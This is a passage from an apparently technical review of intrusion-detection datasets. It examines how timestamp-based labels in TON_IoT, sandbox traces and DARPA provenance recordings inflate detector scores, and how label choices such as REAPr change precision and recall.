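A detector that perfectly recognised malicious activity on this machine would raise alarms at seconds 2, 3 and 4. Against these labels, it would have one true alarm, two false alarms and one missed attack, at second 1, giving a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1/2. A program that only compared the time with the log would have a precision and recall of 1.

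The label therefore describes what the attackers were doing, not what the processes on this machine did. Effects of an attack that continue after the log entries stop are labeled normal. The rule can also fail when two machines' clocks differ by a second, or when an attack falls between two records.

How often this happens in TON_IoT depends on what the log contains. According to UNSW's page, the team labelled all its datasets by attackers' addresses and timestamps, so the log may list the times when an attack machine was sending traffic. If so, a backdoor that stays on the victim after the attacker disconnects would count as normal.

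The log may also have left out attacks on other machines, in which case second 1 would be labelled normal. UNSW's page says that the team recorded its sources in parallel. If the team had also used one shared log and matched records by time alone, the two Windows machines should have the same types of attack. But only Windows 7 has ransomware and backdoor records, and only Windows 10 has DoS and MITM records. Either the team matched each machine to its own attacks or it recorded the machines at different times, and neither the paper nor the page says which. Matching by victim would remove errors like the one at second 1, but not those at seconds 3 and 4.

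The Linux paper does not explain the labelling, but if UNSW's description applies, every process that atop listed during an attack was labelled as an attack. Suppose atop lists 50 processes while someone guesses passwords, and only two of them handle the login attempts. The other 48 would also be labelled "password", even if they were doing exactly what they had done a minute earlier.

### What the "authentic" ground truth secures

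In the Windows paper, Moustafa and colleagues call their ground truth "authentic" and write that the labelling proves the fidelity of the recorded security events. The labelling does have some important strengths. The team launched the attacks itself, with known tools, so nobody had to guess from the recordings whether an attack had taken place. The labels did not come from an existing detector, so they could not include a detector's mistakes. The team also published the log, which lets other researchers apply a different rule, such as leaving out the minutes after each attack. Users of the KDD Cup 1999 table cannot do this because it has no start times.

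A log of launched attacks doesn't show whether an attack reached a particular machine, worked, or changed any of the counters. Engelen and colleagues could check the packets in CICIDS2017 and found attacks that had failed. A counter such as total disk activity gives researchers much less to check. To label records by an attack's effects, a researcher would need to know which process caused which event, and the Windows counters don't include that information.

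### The four routes in the host files

Source identity is probably not a direct problem within one Windows file, because all its records come from the same machine and the features that the paper describes do not include the attacker's address. This is an inference from how the team built the files. Merging the two Windows files would create the problem, because a model could then learn that ransomware occurs only on the Windows 7 machine.

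The network files contain addresses. Friji and colleagues list the attack flows from ten of the 19 attacker addresses. The busiest sent 38% of these flows, so no single address identifies nearly all attacks, as the firewall's address does in CICIDS2017. A model could still learn to recognize attacks from a short list of addresses.

Recording time predicts the label because the team used timestamps to assign the labels. How well a model could use recording time to classify new records depends on the attack schedule. The model would need to learn only a few time intervals if each attack ran for one long stretch, but many if short attacks alternated with normal activity. The papers don't include the schedule, so the strength of this shortcut is unknown. In the Linux files, the process number may also indicate the time, at least until the numbering restarts.

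The background activity was probably too regular, because a traffic generator and sensor scripts run much the same way all day. On an office computer, a software update or a large download can raise the same counters as an attack. Nobody seems to have compared how much normal records vary in TON_IoT and on working computers.

The labelling rule is documented, but no published count shows how many records are labelled as attacks while the machine was unaffected, or as normal while an attack was still having effects. Learning either kind of error can raise a detector's score.

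### Ten "most correlated" features

The Windows paper lists ten features for each system as the "most correlated" and recommends them for training detectors. The name is misleading because Moustafa and colleagues selected the features for their correlation with each other rather than with attacks. They removed the label before calculating the correlations and kept features with a coefficient of at least 0.85.

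When two features are highly correlated, one is usually redundant. The Windows 7 list includes the rate of bytes received under two nearly identical names, and several overlapping measures of how much data the processes read and write. Researchers often look for such pairs to delete one feature from each.

In *A Distributed Intrusion Detection System using Machine Learning for IoT*, Gad, Haggag and colleagues (2022) nevertheless adopted both lists as the "most relevant" features. Their scores were still very high, so even features chosen without regard to the label separate the two classes well.

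The "current bandwidth" entry in the Windows 10 list looks odd because it measures the speed of the network connection in bits per second, not the amount of traffic, and that speed should normally stay the same on a virtual machine. To correlate with anything, it must have changed during the recording, perhaps because someone restarted or reconfigured the machine. If it changed between a normal session and an attack session, the feature would reveal which session a record came from. Plotting its value over time would show whether this happened.

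### Neighbouring records in training and test data

The Windows paper suggests using 70% of the records for training and 30% for testing, or using k-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into k parts and tests on each in turn. If researchers assign the records at random, as they commonly do, records from neighbouring moments end up in both the training and test sets.

Suppose a random 70/30 split places an attack record in the test set, and that record has another attack record just before it and just after it. The chance that both neighbours are also in the test set is about 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so there is about a 91% chance that the model trained on at least one of them. Memory use often changes little from one record to the next, so the model may only need to recognise a record nearly identical to one it trained on.

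Splitting the data by session would prevent this, but the smallest classes may come from a single session. If the 15 MITM records do, they would all be in the training data or all in the test data.

### Published scores on the host files

Gad and colleagues split the smaller files 70/30. The table shows the errors of XGBoost, a decision-tree method, except for the Linux memory file, where a random forest did best.

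| File and features | Test records | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 10, all features | 6,332 | 0 | 0 |
| Windows 10, ten features | 6,332 | 1 | 2 |
| Windows 7, all features | 4,794 | 3 | 1 |
| Windows 7, ten features | 4,794 | 42 | 22 |
| Linux process file | 48,034 | 181 | 158 |
| Linux memory file | 42,034 | 83 | 42 |

The paper reports removing the timestamp from the network and Linux data but does not say whether it was also removed from the Windows data. The timestamp cannot fully explain the model's high accuracy, because the model made only three errors on Windows 10 using ten features that do not include it.

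The Linux results are the most puzzling, because the random forest classified 99.7% of the memory records correctly. If every process listed during an attack had the attack label, many uninvolved processes should look the same in both classes, and no detector could tell them apart. Perhaps few uninvolved processes were active, or the team used a narrower labelling rule than UNSW's page suggests. The features may also indicate when a record was made. Gad and colleagues removed the process name and timestamp but do not mention removing the process number, which a model could use to recognise a process that ran only during an attack, or one whose memory use it had already seen a moment earlier. Retraining without the process number, on whole sessions, would help to decide between these explanations.

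The creators' own results on Linux were much worse. In the Linux paper, Moustafa and colleagues ran 11 anomaly-detection methods on the disk file. Six of them found every DDoS record, but none found more than 41% of the password-guessing records, and no method found more than 70% of attacks overall. They report no false-positive rates, so even the perfect results are hard to interpret.

The contrast with XGBoost is weak evidence that many attack records look ordinary but share some mark that a classifier can learn from labels. Classifiers trained on labels usually do better anyway, and the two teams tested different files.

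Dobrojevic, Zivkovic and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Internet of Things security by enhanced sine cosine metaheuristics*, trained a neural network to name the type of attack. Its accuracy was 98.67% on Windows 7 and 96.65% on Windows 10. They then examined which features the model used by applying SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The first feature they name for both systems is the size of the "paged pool", an area of memory for system objects that Windows can move to disk when it doesn't need them. The rates of outgoing traffic and of read and write operations also mattered.

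Dobrojevic and colleagues conclude that higher memory use is a sign of a real attack, and say that practice has confirmed this "countless times". They may be right about some attacks, since a flood of connections can use up memory. But the paged pool can also grow while a computer stays on and shrink when it restarts. The model may therefore have learned how long the machine had been running when each attack took place. SHAP shows that the model used the feature, but not why the feature predicted the label. Comparing attack records with the normal records just before them would help test this explanation. If the paged pool was already high before the attack, the attack did not cause it.

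In their results, one Windows 7 attack class has a recall of 0.833 with all eight versions of the model, which is what five correct answers out of six would give. The only class that small is XSS, but the Windows paper lists just four XSS records in the whole dataset, so the files that people download may differ from those the paper describes.

### No audit of the host files found

A search found no independent audit of the Windows and Linux files and no test that trained a detector on one machine and evaluated it on another, though less prominent work may exist. In 2023 Friji and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reported a problem in TON_IoT that could affect machine-learning results, though they found that it shared, to a small degree, CICIDS2017's fault of splitting one connection into several flows. *AI-driven cybersecurity for industrial internet of things*, a review of datasets,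 says TON_IoT's main drawback is the memory and preprocessing it requires, and does not criticise its labels.

A test across the two Windows machines would take some preparation because their records have different numbers of features, and some feature names include the model of the network card. A researcher would have to match the shared counters and leave out attack types that only one machine has. DDoS, password guessing, injection and scanning would remain, each with more than 200 records on both machines.

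Studies of the network files have continued to report high scores. *Security Audit of IoT Device Networks* reports that several studies exceeded 99.5% accuracy and says that separating attacks from normal traffic is apparently "well-solved under controlled conditions". It audits the devices' security, not the dataset's labels. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest reached 99.79%. The same paper shows how much results depend on the set-up. Its naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method, reached 77.31%, while two earlier studies reported 46.40% and 80.46% for the same method on TON_IoT.

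### Malware detectors outside the laboratory

Security companies often run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what each program does. These traces are a kind of host data related to TON_IoT's, and companies can train malware detectors on them. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues tested whether such detectors also work on people's own computers, or endpoints.

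Kaya and colleagues collected traces of about 150,000 programs from two commercial sandboxes. They also used endpoint traces that an antivirus company had recorded on Windows computers in more than 100 countries in the first half of 2018. After processing, the endpoint data comprised about a million traces from 900 malicious and 25,000 harmless programs. All the sandbox and endpoint traces listed events such as creating a file, starting a process or changing a Windows setting. The researchers trained on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested on later ones.

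The table gives the recall of the best of their three methods, which looks for short sequences of events. They set each detector to allow a 1% false-positive rate.

| Training traces | Test traces | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox 1 | Sandbox 1 | 93.2% |
| Sandbox 1 | Sandbox 1, with the endpoints' mix of malware | 63.2% |
| Sandbox 1 | Sandbox 2 | 63.5% |
| Sandbox 1 | Endpoints | 16.7% |
| Endpoints | Endpoints | 49.5% |

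Artifacts explain only part of the drop in recall from 93.2% to 16.7%. On an endpoint, simpler checks block well-known malware before it runs, so the detector has to classify only the harder cases. When Kaya and colleagues gave the sandbox test the same mix of malware families as the endpoints, recall fell by 30 points even though the environment stayed the same. The remaining 46.5 points are a better estimate of the effect of moving from the sandbox to real computers, though programs from one family can still differ in difficulty.

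The endpoint results are too favourable in some respects. The endpoint data contained few malicious programs, so Kaya and colleagues used the test data to choose the best settings for their models. When they instead chose settings by performance on sandbox 1, as a developer without endpoint data would have to, recall on endpoints was only 11.2%.

Kaya and colleagues also found more than 100 features that predicted malware in one sandbox and nowhere else. For example, a file name containing "Spotify" appeared in 3% of the training programs from sandbox 2, all of them malicious, and in 0.2% of the endpoint programs, none of them malicious. They attribute such features to the software installed on each sandbox, which makes them shortcut features.

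Trace length was another shortcut. Some malware stops early when it detects a sandbox, so very short sandbox traces often belong to malware. The detector also gave higher scores to very short traces from endpoints, where they do not often belong to malware.

Sandboxes also made normal activity too regular. Kaya and colleagues measured the distance between traces by how well they compress together, with values near 0 for almost identical traces. For programs from the maker of the Opera browser, the average distance was 0.05 within sandbox 1 and 0.69 between endpoints. The launcher for the game Roblox started the game on people's computers but never in a sandbox, where nobody clicked the button. A detector trained in the sandbox therefore had no examples of one of the program's most ordinary actions.

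TON_IoT's normal activity also came from scripts, so detectors trained on it could fail for similar reasons. The drop in performance would not be the same size, because the Windows files count activity across a whole machine, while these traces follow one program.

Kaya and colleagues tried to remove the detector's dependence on the environment by training it to represent traces of the same program similarly, even if they came from different sandboxes. Together with a more realistic mix of malware in the training data, this raised recall on endpoints to about 22%. For detectors trained on endpoint traces, a similar method and less rigid labels for doubtful programs raised recall from about 49% to 52%.

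## 2025 and 2026: audits of the DARPA provenance datasets

Unlike TON_IoT's Windows counters, provenance datasets record what each process did to which file or network connection, so an investigator can follow an attack step by step. Detectors that use these data are usually tested on recordings from a DARPA research programme. In 2025 and 2026, several teams examined these recordings and found that much of the normal activity repeats, that many attacks are easy to spot, and that a plain list of program names can compete with neural networks.

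### From five events to a graph

Jiang, Bilot and colleagues (2025), in *Orthrus*, illustrate provenance with five log entries from Nginx, a web server program:

1. Nginx receives data from the address IP1.
2. Nginx opens the file index.html.
3. Nginx reads index.html.
4. Nginx sends data to IP1.
5. Nginx closes index.html.

The graph of these events has three nodes: the Nginx process, the file and the connection to IP1. Each event becomes an edge with a type and a time. The edges show that IP1 sent a request, the server read a page, and data then went back to IP1.

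Suppose a visitor now exploits a flaw in the server, and Nginx starts a program called /tmp/update, which connects to another address, IP2. The graph gains two nodes and two edges. An investigator who notices the connection to IP2 can trace it back through the new program and Nginx to IP1. But if Nginx has served 10,000 visitors since it started, each is a possible cause, a problem researchers call dependency explosion.

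Whoever builds the graph must also decide what counts as one node. Identifying a process by its file path alone puts every run of Nginx in the same node, while including the process ID gives each run its own. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, built graphs from the same recording with different rules. One rule for network connections gave 4,463 nodes and another gave 24,623. Depending on the rules, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for the detector MAGIC ranged from 0.53, close to guessing, to 0.81.

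### How a detector scores a process

Most provenance detectors are anomaly detectors that learn from graphs of normal activity. Many use a graph neural network (GNN), which describes each node by a list of numbers calculated from the node's own attributes, such as a program name, and those of its neighbours. After one round, the numbers for Nginx also reflect its neighbours index.html and IP1.

The network is then trained on a task whose answers are already in the recording. Orthrus, for example, learns to predict the type of each event from the two nodes it connects. If the trained model gives "read" a probability of 0.9 when Nginx reads index.html, its error is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. If it gives a probability of 0.01 to Nginx starting /tmp/update, the error is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. A detector can score each process by the largest error among its events and raise an alarm when the score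 passes a threshold.

Other detectors use different tasks. FLASH predicts whether a node is a process, a file or a connection. MAGIC hides parts of the graph, learns to reconstruct them, and then measures how far each node lies from the normal ones. KAIROS scores events and combines the scores to judge a period of time. R-CAID adds information about the root causes of each node's activity. The scores from all of these detectors measure how unfamiliar something is rather than how harmful it is.

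### The recordings

DARPA's Transparent Computing programme funded teams that built software for tracking what happens inside a computer. According to Fraunhofer FKIE, five such systems recorded the programme's data: CADETS, ClearScope, FiveDirections, THEIA and TRACE. Each dataset is named after the system that recorded it. During exercises called engagements, attackers broke into the monitored machines while other activity continued. Researchers mostly use data from Engagement 3 (E3) and Engagement 5 (E5), along with two later datasets.

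| Dataset | Recorded | Computers | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | April 2018 | machines monitored by the five systems | several per system, on different days |
| E5 | May 2019 | machines monitored by the five systems | more sophisticated as the exercise went on |
| OpTC | September 2019 | 1,000 Windows 10 computers and some servers | three, on the last three days |
| ATLASv2 | July 2022 | two Windows computers | ten scenarios on one and six on the other, over two days |

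The datasets have little documentation. Fraunhofer FKIE found no account of how the five teams collected their data, and DARPA warned that some of the recordings have missing records or no useful activity. Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud (2025) note that nobody documented the normal activity in OpTC.

### Repeating background and conspicuous attacks

Liu, Inam and colleagues (2025) set out to describe what these datasets contain in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs*. (This is Jason Liu, not the Liu who examined CICIDS2017.) They observe that researchers usually ask only whether the attacks are realistic, although attacks make up a tiny part of the logs. They analyse neighbourhoods, each made up of a node and what surrounds it in the graph. By plotting when each neighbourhood occurs, they show the contents of a dataset of more than 100 gigabytes in one picture.

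To find out how synthetic the background activity is, they used autocorrelation, which measures how well a series of counts matches a delayed copy of itself. If x_t is the number of times a neighbourhood occurs in minute t, and x̄ is the average, the standard formula for a delay of k minutes is

r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)²

A script that checks for mail every ten minutes gives a value near 1 at a delay of ten minutes, while a person who checks at irregular times gives no such peak. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for neighbourhoods with activity at regular intervals and used them to identify periodic behaviour in the test data.

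They also measured how conspicuous the attacks are by checking whether the neighbourhood of each piece of attack behaviour had already occurred as normal activity in the training data. An attack was more conspicuous if a larger share of its neighbourhoods had never occurred there.

An invented test set shows how both properties affect a detector's scores:

| Test records | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
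| Normal, on a regular schedule | 9,000 | 0 |
| Normal, irregular | 1,000 | 100 |
| Attack, unlike anything in training | 80 | 80 |
| Attack, resembling normal activity | 20 | 5 |

The true-negative rate, the share of normal records that raise no alarm, is 99%. Without the scheduled records, it falls to 90%, which raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 10%. Recall is 85% overall but 25% for attacks that resemble normal activity. The same detector would score much worse on a computer with less scheduled work and a more careful attacker.

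Liu and colleagues tested R-CAID, FLASH, KAIROS and a plain GNN on the Transparent Computing recordings, OpTC, ATLASv2 and its predecessor ATLAS. For all four detectors, synthetic background activity greatly inflated the true-negative rate, and conspicuous attacks inflated recall.

Neither property is always a fault. Real servers run backups and updates on a schedule, so a test without repetition would also be unrealistic, and real attackers can be careless. Repetition becomes an artifact when a testbed's scripts produce much more of it than the computers where people will use the detector. Showing this requires a comparison with real machines, because autocorrelation alone can't establish it.

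*A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) gives separate evidence of repetition, based on the similarity of log text instead of timing. Between 6.8% and 39% of the activities in the Transparent Computing data fitted recurring benign patterns. Patterns taken from 1.4% to 3.2% of the logs shrank the search for malicious activity by up to about 52%. This helps investigators, but it also means a detector can learn a good deal of the background from a very small sample.

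### Velox, a simpler detector

Papers on provenance detectors often report almost perfect results. Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight of the leading systems in one software framework to compare them fairly. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, they list nine shortcomings and conclude that the systems are not ready for practical use. For example, some systems set their alarm threshold using scores from the test data, which a deployed detector would not have. Results also vary considerably with the random seed used in training.

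The team also built Velox, a detector based on a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Velox matched or beat more complex systems on many of the DARPA datasets.

Complex graph models may not help much in detecting attacks, or they may help only with attacks and background activity that these datasets don't contain. Comparing models on the same recordings can't show which explanation is correct.

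Bilot and colleagues also introduced Attack Detection Precision (ADP), a measure that counts an attack as detected once the detector finds one part of it. This suits a security team that only needs a reason to start investigating. ADP gives no additional credit for finding the rest of the attack, which the team needs for cleanup.

### A list of program names

In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) asked whether the E3 recordings can show that one design is better than another. They used CADETS, FiveDirections, THEIA and TRACE, with process labels from the REAPr collection. Following the audit by Liu and colleagues, they excluded from scoring a group of CADETS nodes affected by recording errors. They used only the last part of the THEIA recording because the settings of the program that generated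 the normal activity had changed earlier.

They tested Velox, Orthrus, MAGIC and their own model, Theseus, five times each. They reserved the final two to four days of each recording for testing. A process set off an alarm if it scored higher than every normal process in the validation data, a strict threshold meant to keep false alarms rare.

They compared these models with an allowlist, a rule that involves no machine learning:

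1. During training, note the name and path of every program that runs.
2. During testing, flag every process whose program name or path is not on the list.

At the chosen thresholds, the allowlist had the highest F1 on all four datasets. It also had the highest Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes into account true and false positives and negatives and is about 0 for random guessing. The counts in the table are calculated from the precision and recall that Guerra and colleagues report.

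| Dataset | Attack processes found by the allowlist | False alarms | F1, allowlist | Best F1, learned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | 15 of about 1,430 | 20 | 0.021 | 0.007 (Velox) |
| FiveDirections | 1 of 26 | 321 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| TRACE | 40 of 49 | 658 | 0.107 | 0.008 (Theseus) |
| THEIA | 40 of 67 | 186 | 0.273 | 0.251 (Theseus) |

The allowlist outperformed only very weak detectors. On FiveDirections, it found one attack process and raised hundreds of false alarms, while the neural networks found almost nothing. On CADETS, Velox had a precision of 0.883 and an ADP of 0.870, but its F1 implies that it found only about five of the 1,430 attack processes. That could be enough to alert someone, but nearly all of the investigation would remain.

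The ranking also depends on the strict threshold, which affects the neural networks but not the allowlist. When Guerra and colleagues lowered Velox's threshold on TRACE to 30% of its original value, Velox reached an F1 of 0.162, compared with the allowlist's 0.107, but its false-positive rate was almost nine times as high. On THEIA, lowering Theseus's threshold to 60% of its original value raised its F1 to 0.623, with a false-positive rate of 0.0003 compared with the allowlist's 0.0024. These comparisons unfairly favor the neural networks, because nobody could have known before the test which threshold would work best. But they show that the allowlist's lead in F1 on all four datasets depends on how the thresholds are set.

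A detector doesn't need anything more complicated than program names to get such a score, just as a packet counter was enough to beat Kitsune. But the result doesn't prove that the neural networks rely on program names.

Some papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUC, but a detector can fail despite a high AUC. On TRACE, MAGIC had an AUC of 0.997, so an attack process typically outranked 99.7% of normal ones. Judging by the allowlist figures, the TRACE test data contain about 2.5 million normal processes, and 0.3% of those is about 7,500. An analyst working down the ranking would therefore have to check thousands of harmless processes before finding most of the 49 malicious ones. Average precision, which measures how many of the top-ranked processes are attacks, was 0.006.

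### Why THEIA was different

THEIA was the only dataset on which one learned model clearly outperformed the others. Theseus had an average precision of 0.551, compared with 0.088 for MAGIC, 0.028 for Velox and 0.003 for Orthrus. Theseus works on 15 minutes of activity at a time. Its first network combines each process's attributes with those of its neighbours and of the events between them, producing a vector z. A second network, a Transformer, then reconstructs z as ẑ, and the process's score is the squared distance ‖z − ẑ‖².

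Guerra and colleagues built Theseus themselves, so its results call for some caution. Their final version used counts of each node's connections on three datasets but not on THEIA, and in every case this option had the higher average precision in their comparison. With the counts included, average precision on THEIA would have been 0.312, still far above the other models, so the choice doesn't explain Theseus's lead over them. The settings matter more when comparing Theseus with the allowlist. Removing process-creation events raised Theseus's F1 on THEIA from 0.251 to 0.381, above the allowlist's 0.273, but with a standard deviation of 0.182 over the five runs.

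Their explanation for THEIA is the text in its logs. They calculated how many of the relevant fields (program paths, command lines, file paths and network addresses) contain anything at all, and called this share completeness, C. They measured the variety of the words in each field f by its entropy,

h_f = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of each word. A field in which "sleep" makes up three quarters of the words and "top" the rest has an entropy of 0.81 bits. With 256 equally common words it would be 8 bits. The average over all fields, weighted by the number of filled entries, is H, and the quality of the text is

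Q = C · H

| Dataset | Completeness | Entropy (bits) | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | 24.0% | 7.25 | 1.74 |
| TRACE | 53.0% | 5.56 | 2.95 |
| FiveDirections | 42.4% | 9.35 | 3.97 |
| THEIA | 87.0% | 7.72 | 6.72 |

CADETS has only 130 distinct command strings across nearly 225,000 processes, and a few simple commands, such as "sleep" and "top", account for most of the processes. A model that could detect subtle differences between commands would find almost none here. The dataset also has no program paths, and its average entropy is respectable only because the recorded file names vary a lot. In FiveDirections the commands are varied, but only 3.1% of processes have one.

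Building the graph discards more data. Detectors usually keep only processes, files and network connections, which excludes nearly 60% of the recorded events in THEIA and TRACE. The loss is no smaller in THEIA than in TRACE, so it can't explain why the models' results differed on one dataset and not the other.

The link between Q and the results is only suggestive, because there are just four datasets and FiveDirections is an exception. It has a higher Q than TRACE and CADETS but gave the worst results. The datasets also differ in their attacks, operating systems and background activity, as Guerra and colleagues acknowledge. Theseus had higher average precision than Velox on the first ATLASv2 computer, where Q was 7.29, and lower on the second, where Q was 5.74. The allowlist again had the best F1 on both. On the second computer, it found 12 of 30 attack processes with ten false alarms.

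### Is a new program name a shortcut?

Whether the allowlist exploits a shortcut depends on what would make it fail. An attacker can avoid it by using only programs already on the computer, a tactic known as "living off the land". The rule then fails because the attacker has changed something, as with the signature for "freepics.exe". In this case, a new name is a genuine sign of attack, though a careful attacker can avoid it. Intruders do often bring their own tools, and many companies block any program that is not on an approved list.

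The false alarms, however, depend on what the computer's ordinary users do. Every new application, and many updates, can add a name or path that isn't on the list. If the recorded machines ran the same few programs every day, the allowlist's false-positive rate is lower than it would be in an office, even if attackers behave the same way in both. In that case, part of its score comes from an artifact, the overly regular background activity.

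Guerra and colleagues also tried this kind of rule on a field that varies more, flagging every process in TRACE with a new command line. The rule caught 48 of the 49 attack processes but flagged 690,666 processes in all, more than a quarter of the total.

SAD, the one-byte detector from 2003, also stored values from training and flagged all others. When Mahoney and Chan mixed in real traffic, it lost nearly all the detections it had made by source address. A similar test with program names would probably turn out differently. Adding the programs that real people use to the training data would not put the attacker's tool on the allowlist, unless the tool shared a name and path with one of them. The allowlist would keep many of its detections, but real activity in the test period would raise more false alarms. Guerra and colleagues did not run this test, which would be fairly simple for anyone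 with logs from computers in everyday use.

### Five detectors on company computers

Two security services at a large technology company gave Xiao and colleagues such logs from about 5,000 users' Windows computers and 10,000 Linux cloud servers. For each process, they calculated the share of log entries that were unknown, meaning they had not occurred before. In E3, over 96% of processes had less than 20% unknown entries. On a real computer, only about 65% did, and for about a fifth of processes every entry was unknown. The comparison covers just one real computer, and an entry can be unknown for reasons other than a new program name. Still, it supports the suspicion that the background in E3 is unusually repetitive.

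They then tested MAGIC, FLASH, Orthrus, NodLink and KAIROS, after reproducing each system's published results with its original settings. NodLink looks for unusual processes and relies heavily on text such as command lines.

| Attack in the test data | Training data | Average AUC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged backdoor on an isolated Windows machine | the same machine | 0.867 | 0.738–0.968 |
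| The same backdoor | a real user's Windows computer | 0.599 | 0.263–0.835 |
| The same backdoor | an isolated Linux machine | 0.486 | 0.231–0.722 |
| Real cryptocurrency-mining attack on a cloud server | four earlier days on that server | 0.611 | 0.394–0.922 |
| Real theft of information from a Windows computer | four days on that computer | 0.574 | 0.422–0.937 |

The isolated Windows machine had done little in training except start up, so almost anything the attacker did there was new. The real user had downloaded files and opened network connections, as the attacker did. When FLASH was trained on that user's data, its AUC fell from 0.900 to 0.263 and its false-positive rate rose from 5% to 83%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the general drop to the overlap between the user's activity and the attack. Liu and colleagues would predict such a drop when an attack becomes less conspicuous, but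 the user's computer also differed from the test machine in other ways, so the overlap may not be the only cause.

Xiao and colleagues also report that AUC fell by 38.03% when the training and test platforms differed. The figure is in percentage points and applies only to training on Linux and testing on Windows. When the detectors were trained on Windows and tested on Linux, average AUC rose to 0.642, from 0.506 when they were both trained and tested on Linux. That baseline was no better than chance, so AUC had little room to fall.

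In the information-theft attack, the intruder was already on the computer when recording began, so the training data contained malicious activity. Four of the five detectors performed close to chance. The fifth, NodLink, had an AUC of 0.937 because the attacker's behaviour was still rare compared with everything else.

NodLink was also far ahead on the mining attack. The intruder had encoded the commands to hide their meaning, but the encoded text was so unusual that it revealed the attack. Unusual text can therefore be a useful sign of attack on real computers too. The size of NodLink's lead is less certain, because Xiao and colleagues labelled nodes as malicious by the names of known malicious processes and files. That may favour a detector that uses names and commands over one that relies mainly on the shape of the graph. They also used a rule-based detector to help find the attacks, so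 the test could not include attacks that such rules miss.

NodLink succeeded but raised 39,830 false alarms on a single server. Many were repeated runs of the same programs, and they came from only 321 distinct entities, a more manageable number to check. Orthrus raised nine false alarms but found only nine of the 31,729 malicious nodes.

The researchers also trained the detectors on one day of activity from another computer, where new file names, commands and addresses appeared every day, and ran them for the following week, when there was no attack. MAGIC, FLASH and NodLink each flagged more than 23% of what they examined. One day is very little training, and a longer period would presumably have reduced some kinds of false alarm but not others. About half of those from MAGIC and FLASH were for activities that had occurred in training but were rare, such as a Windows process that ran over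 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information. NodLink's came mainly from changes in names, commands and addresses, which would also cause false alarms with an allowlist.

Xiao and colleagues cut NodLink's false-positive rate from about 25% to about 10% by grouping similar processes and treating the frequent ones as harmless. At the lower rate, a computer that runs 20,000 harmless processes a day would still produce about 2,000 false alarms.

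## 2020 to 2026: how attack labels are made and what better labels change

The real attacks in Xiao and colleagues' tests had no labels, so the researchers searched the logs for the names of known malicious processes and files. Other teams have labelled the public DARPA recordings differently, and the same alarms can have a precision of 0.94 under one team's labels and almost zero under another's. Newer labelling methods are more precise and correct errors, but correcting a label doesn't remove any artifacts from the rest of the record.

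### Four ways to label an attack

The crudest method used to label host data is matching timestamps, as the TON_IoT team did. Most provenance datasets allow a better method because they record which process did what.

The simplest improvement is to search the logs for indicators, such as names and addresses, taken from an attack report. DARPA released the E3 recordings without labels, but Fraunhofer FKIE notes that they came with a description of the attacks from which users can extract indicators. For ATLASv2, the known indicators include a web domain, a file named payload.exe and two combinations of address and port. The search misses whatever the report left out. It can also wrongly flag harmless programs, such as a virus scanner that opens payload.exe.

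In *A New Hope for DARPA OpTC*, Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud (2025) found such gaps in the OpTC documentation. In the first attack scenario, four computers that the documentation does not mention contacted the attackers' control server in exactly the same pattern as the known victims. In each of the other two scenarios, one undocumented computer did something similar. The team labelled these connections malicious, but the dataset has no host logs for the computers, so nobody can check what happened on them.

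Majorczyk and colleagues labelled the host logs by building process trees. They started from the process IDs of the attackers' malware and added details such as remote-desktop sessions and injections into other processes. They then worked out which process had started which, checked each one for a malicious parent, and labelled everything the malicious processes did. If the malware starts an ordinary Windows command prompt, this method labels the command prompt too, which a search for malware names would miss.

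Windows reuses process numbers, so matching events to processes by number needs care. On one OpTC computer, a program called conhost.exe had the number 4772 and ended late on 20 September 2019. Almost four hours later, Windows gave 4772 to a new process, cmd.exe, and a process with that number ended 45 milliseconds later. The log attached this second ending to the permanent identifier of conhost.exe, so conhost.exe ends twice in a graph built from the log.

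Jason Liu and colleagues released a set of attack labels called REAPr in 2023. According to Guerra and colleagues, the labels cover the processes that are reached both by tracing cause and effect forward from the start of an attack and by tracing backward from its final effects.

The most fine-grained labels apply to single log entries. The 2026 dataset with 70 attack sessions, mentioned in the opening section, marks each malicious entry with a technique from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. DEDALE, from Majorczyk's team, labels two classes of entry, which Fraunhofer FKIE describes as those clearly linked to a malicious action and those that are consequences of one. Such labels take a lot of expert work, and Peng, Zhang and colleagues try to automate it in *AutoLabel*.

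### REAPr on a small graph

Return to the web server Nginx from the previous section, and suppose the following happens:

1. An attacker at the address IP1 sends Nginx a request that exploits a flaw.
2. Nginx starts the program /tmp/update.
3. /tmp/update starts a scanner, which looks for other machines to attack, finds none and exits.
4. /tmp/update reads a customer database.
5. /tmp/update sends the data to the address IP2.
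6. /tmp/update writes a log file.
7. The nightly backup program copies the log file.

The root cause is the request from IP1, and the final impact is the transfer to IP2. The forward trace follows events from IP1 to everything the request could have influenced. The backward trace follows events from IP2 back to everything that could have influenced the transfer.

| Process | Forward trace | Backward trace | Label |
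|---|---|---|---|
| Nginx | reached | reached | attack |
| /tmp/update | reached | reached | attack |
| Scanner | reached | not reached | contaminated |
| Backup program | reached | not reached | contaminated |
| Service manager that started Nginx | not reached | reached | normal |
| Mail server | not reached | not reached | normal |

"Contaminated" processes don't count for or against a detector. Suppose a detector flags /tmp/update, the scanner and the backup program. Leaving out the contaminated processes gives it a precision of 1/1 and a recall of 1/2, because it missed Nginx. Precision would be 1/3 if they counted as normal, whereas counting them as attacks would give a precision of 3/3 and a recall of 3/4.

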